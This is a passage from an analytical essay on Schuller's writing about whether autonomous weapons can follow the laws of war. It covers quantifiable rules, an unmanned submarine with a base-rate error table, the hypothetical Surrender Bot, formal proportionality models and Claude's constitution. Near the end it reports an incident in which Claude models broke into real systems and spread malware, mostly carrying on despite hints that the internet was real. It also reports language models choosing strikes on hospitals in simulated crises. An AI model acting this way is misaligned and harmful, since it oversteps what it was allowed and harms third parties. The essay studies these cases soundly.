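The resemblance is not evidence of influence. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the department's first formal guidance to 2012, five years before Schuller's article. CNAS also notes that states agreed in 2019 that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force must be retained. Both Schuller and the ICRC could accept that wording, which probably helps explain why states could agree on it.

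American policy was still in dispute in 2026. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argued that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control, the standard Schuller had moved away from. The Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had also exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

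The 2023 definition covers both an old anti-missile gun with fixed rules and a drone that learns and flies over a city. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but treats the spread of modern AI into ground operations and urban areas as more urgent.

Schuller told the ICRC's experts in 2016 to stop trying to define these weapons as a group. Under the reasonable predictability test, a lawyer could distinguish the gun from the drone by their authorities and capabilities, whatever anyone called them. The Pentagon would still need a definition to decide which weapons get extra scrutiny.

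## Which rules of war did Schuller think a machine could follow?

Schuller thought a machine was most likely to follow a rule of war when people could state what the rule requires as a number. Distinction, the rule against attacking civilians, can meet that condition in the deep sea, where the machine only has to work out whether an object is an enemy submarine. The rule against unnecessary suffering probably can't, because nobody has a measure of how much suffering is necessary. Schuller made this argument in the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, in *I/S: A Journal of Law and Policy for the Information Society*, but claimed only that compliance with international humanitarian law depends "in part" on whether people can put a weapon's goals into numbers.

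### Numbers and proxies

Schuller's argument starts from a claim he took from the OpenAI interview, that AI needs numerical goals. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, because someone can count the dead and see whether the machine met it. A soldier ordered to "do the right thing", which is not a numerical goal, could fall back on values and common sense. Schuller thought software had neither, and that it cared about its goals no more than a sewing machine cares about the clothes.

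When people can't measure a goal directly, they can sometimes use a proxy standard, a measurable goal that stands in for it. Schuller's example was YouTube, which can easily count clicks. If the company instead wanted to show viewers what they "should" see, it would have to decide what that was and then find a way to measure success. It might count searches for a racist slogan as a proxy, but fewer searches wouldn't necessarily mean less racism.

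The five-civilian limit is also a proxy, although Schuller didn't call it one, because proportionality has no fixed limit on civilian deaths. A machine that kept to the limit might kill four civilians to hit one rifleman, which could be unlawful. It would have to pass up an attack that would kill six civilians and destroy a headquarters directing an offensive, even though that attack could be lawful. The machine would also have to recognize civilians to count them, a problem Schuller set aside.

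Armies already use numbers like this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, according to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which draws on an earlier study of leaked documents and testimony. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for referring urban strikes upward was reportedly 35. But these numbers determined who had to approve a strike. A person still judged whether it was lawful, and a weapon out of contact with its commanders can't refer the hard cases to anyone.

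### The submarine

Schuller's favorable example is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines during a war between states. It collects intercepted signals and data on a vessel's sound and movement, and tries to rule out sea life and friendly forces. It then calculates a percentage certainty that it has found an enemy submarine, and attacks if that percentage is above a cutoff set by people. Fixed rules could also stop an attack, for example if the target were in a harbor or close to an unidentified vessel.

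The undersea location makes the legal problem much easier. Few civilians travel at the depth of military submarines, so a mistake is less likely to kill any. Whether an object is an enemy submarine is also a question of fact. Schuller thought that whether someone in a crowded city is a fighter was a question of fact too, but that the technology of the time was poorly suited to telling a fighter from a civilian nearby.

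Schuller anticipated the objection that someone should be on board, or at least in contact, to override mistakes, and answered that this would make the submarine much less effective. A crew makes noise, needs air and supplies, and can't survive as deep, and a vessel that has to communicate is easier to detect. These are good reasons for a navy to want to leave people out. Whether it can do so safely depends on the percentage and the cutoff, and Schuller wrote little about how to choose the cutoff or check the percentage.

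### What the percentage can hide

The following example is not Schuller's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the submarine detects 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are enemy submarines and 990 are whales, wrecks, friendly vessels and so on. It flags 9 of the 10 enemy submarines and about 10 (1%) of the other 990. It therefore makes about 19 attacks, and about 10 of them are mistakes.

A system that correctly ignores 99% of the wrong contacts is thus wrong in more than half of its attacks. This happens because the wrong contacts are so much more common that even a small error rate produces slightly more false alarms than correct detections. The share of correct attacks changes enormously with the mix of contacts, even if the machine stays exactly the same:

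| Enemy submarines per 1,000 contacts | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | about 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | about 91% |
| 500 | 450 | 5 | about 99% |

Suppose the navy had trained and tested the software on recordings in which half the contacts were enemy submarines. About 99% of the contacts it flagged in the test would be enemy submarines. The software might then report 99% certainty at sea, where the correct figure was 48%. A cutoff of 95% wouldn't help, because the inflated scores would pass it. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common enemy submarines are in the patrol area, but in wartime they would partly be guessing, and the enemy would have good reason to release decoys.

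Even with accurate scores, people have to choose the cutoff, and that choice depends on values as well as statistics. Suppose a stricter cutoff let the machine flag 7 of the 10 enemy submarines and only 1 of the other 990 contacts. The machine would make eight attacks, one of them mistaken, but three enemy submarines would escape and could sink ships.

It also matters what the mistaken attacks hit. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers argue, much as Schmitt does about empty deserts, that a weapon designed for use underwater isn't necessarily indiscriminate, even if it often mistakes civilian objects for military ones. If most of the ten mistaken attacks hit whales and wrecks, the main consequences might be wasted torpedoes and a submarine that had given away its position. Hitting a neutral country's submarine would be much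 worse because it would have a crew on board. A neutral submarine might also sound a lot like an enemy vessel, but Schuller's description doesn't mention neutral submarines.

The submarine is still a good example for Schuller, but mostly because few civilians are in the deep sea. The same error rates would be intolerable in a city.

### Surrender Bot

Schuller's unfavorable example is a robot called Surrender Bot, which enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the troops. It carries a laser that can cut through body armor, and its makers want it to win while killing as few enemy soldiers as possible, partly to make reconciliation easier after the war. In a laboratory and then on the battlefield, it learns which uses of the laser are best at making people surrender. Its operators don't know in advance whom it will target or where on the body it will aim.

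The robot works very well. It kills some soldiers instantly with a shot to the forehead and cuts off the legs of others. It generally kills leaders first. It deliberately injures some soldiers so that their screams will persuade others nearby to surrender. Fixed rules prevent it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

Whether this is unlawful depends partly on whether the suffering is unnecessary, and Schuller thought people could debate that for hours without agreeing, even in ordinary cases. He gave the example of a soldier who bayonets an enemy and then twists the blade. Twisting causes more pain but also helps to make the wound fatal, and the soldier may lawfully keep attacking an enemy who is still in the fight. Another example is a barrage that mixes high explosive with white phosphorus. Phosphorus causes horrible burns, but the mixture destroys a fuel depot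 efficiently because the explosive breaks open the tanks and the phosphorus lights the fuel.

Surrender Bot has a measurable goal, since its makers can count surrenders, but causing pain can be an effective way to increase the count. The makers have no number for the point at which more suffering is no longer justified. Schuller thought this limit was arguably harder to quantify than proportionality, because the law has no clear benchmark to weigh an enemy's suffering against. The amount of suffering doesn't settle whether it is lawful, since even minor suffering can be unnecessary and massive suffering can be lawful.

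The makers could instead write a list of forbidden acts. Treaty law already bans using the laser to blind people, and programmers and lawyers could add other acts, such as shooting people in the kneecaps. But the makers would have to assume that the robot might do anything not on the list, including things no human would consider. It might learn to shoot the weapons out of soldiers' hands, which would be wonderful, or it might slice small pieces off their bodies or lobotomize them.

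A much tighter limit would allow the robot only to kill instantly or wait. Schuller thought this would make it predictable to the enemy and little better than older weapons. If it waited too often, it would also be less likely to survive. It would arguably kill more soldiers than necessary, because it could no longer wound them or frighten them into surrendering. Limits tight enough to prevent conduct that no human would choose would therefore also remove much of the reason for using AI.

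I think Schuller overstated the first half of this dilemma. A robot permitted only to kill instantly or wait could still choose its route through a building and when to strike, and the enemy might find both very hard to predict. Schuller's 2017 article had already allowed for this kind of unpredictability. The second half is more convincing, because nobody can list every cruel way to use a laser.

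### Later attempts to quantify the law

Some later researchers have tried to write the targeting rules as formulas. Kwik and colleagues propose a model that gives each possible attack one number for expected civilian harm and another for expected military advantage. An attack is proportionate if harm divided by advantage is no greater than a fixed threshold, *p*. An attack that scores 4 for harm and 10 for advantage has a ratio of 0.4, so it would be lawful if *p* were 0.5 but unlawful if *p* were 0.3. When several attacks are possible, another formula picks the one with the lowest ratio.

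The same researchers, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, developed the model further in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). They cite Schuller's article among works that mostly discuss the problem from a legal point of view and offer no computational solution. They concede that balancing harm against advantage is the easy part and that the key difficulty is assigning numbers to each. Any commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is much less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

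They suggest that programmers could write a formula for these values or software could learn them from examples scored by people. Either method would produce a proxy standard in Schuller's sense. The subjective judgment moves from the commander to the people who score the examples and choose *p*, who may be far from the battlefield and know nothing about the particular attack.

Even the simple part can go wrong. The 2023 version replaces civilian harm with a score for civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises. An attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than *p* times that score. Taken literally, this means an attack could fail the test because it offered too much military advantage, even if civilian harm stayed the same. Under the law, however, a greater advantage can justify more harm. The mistake is easy to fix, but a weapons reviewer who trusted the formula without checking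 it would miss it.

Uncertainty is a further problem. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation that repeatedly recalculates proportionality as conditions change. The simulation began with a lawful balance, which was fragile when the environment was highly uncertain. This is limited evidence about real operations, because the model calculated military advantage partly from how much authority people had given the machine.

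Schuller asked which existing rules suit a machine. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects armed forces to make the rules more numerical so that machines can apply them. For example, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and Vestner suggests that a military could define the absence of doubt as 80% certainty. Vestner argues that the threshold can never be below 50%. Only 48% of the imaginary submarine's attacks were correct, so they would fall short of that minimum if it applied to them.

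Vestner also expects commanders to start using these thresholds when they make decisions without AI. That could make the law clearer, but it might also lead people to ignore whatever is hard to measure. This could happen with Surrender Bot's rule against attacking the wounded. Deciding whether an injured soldier is out of the fight has traditionally depended on common sense and good faith, and Vestner thinks algorithms will probably either disregard the soldier's intentions or infer them from visible behavior. Vestner also points to a warning in the American military's own manual that deciding whether civilian harm is excessive "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis".

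Numbers may be more useful for testing a machine than for instructing it. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chose actions for six imaginary countries. Drinkall then counted the strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. All three models chose some, but Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation, almost four times the 0.90 averaged by Google's Gemini-2.5. This comparison did not require anyone to define "the right thing" in numbers. Newer models have since replaced all three, and none was built for military use.

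### Goals written in prose

Schuller's premise that people must give AI its goals as numbers no longer holds, because developers now train language models partly on principles written in ordinary prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules and gives reasons, in the hope that the model will respond sensibly to situations nobody foresaw.

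Anthropic explains in its announcement of the constitution that Claude uses the document to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Training still adjusts numbers inside the model, but people don't have to supply a numerical goal. They can write something fairly close to "do the right thing", which Schuller thought impossible in 2019.

Writing a goal in prose doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it as intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts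 of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Neither document concerns weapons. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and the incidents happened in exercises where the models were asked to carry out cyberattacks without the usual safeguards. But the assessment is relevant to reasonable predictability, Schuller's legal test, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A weapons reviewer also has to judge from tests how a system will behave in conditions the tests may not have covered.

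Surrender Bot's makers could now describe unnecessary suffering in prose and train the robot on thousands of examples judged by lawyers. That might work better than a list of forbidden injuries, but it would be harder to show in advance what the robot would do. Askell and colleagues accept the same tradeoff for Claude, but they favor clear rules where mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical. That would presumably include most decisions to kill.
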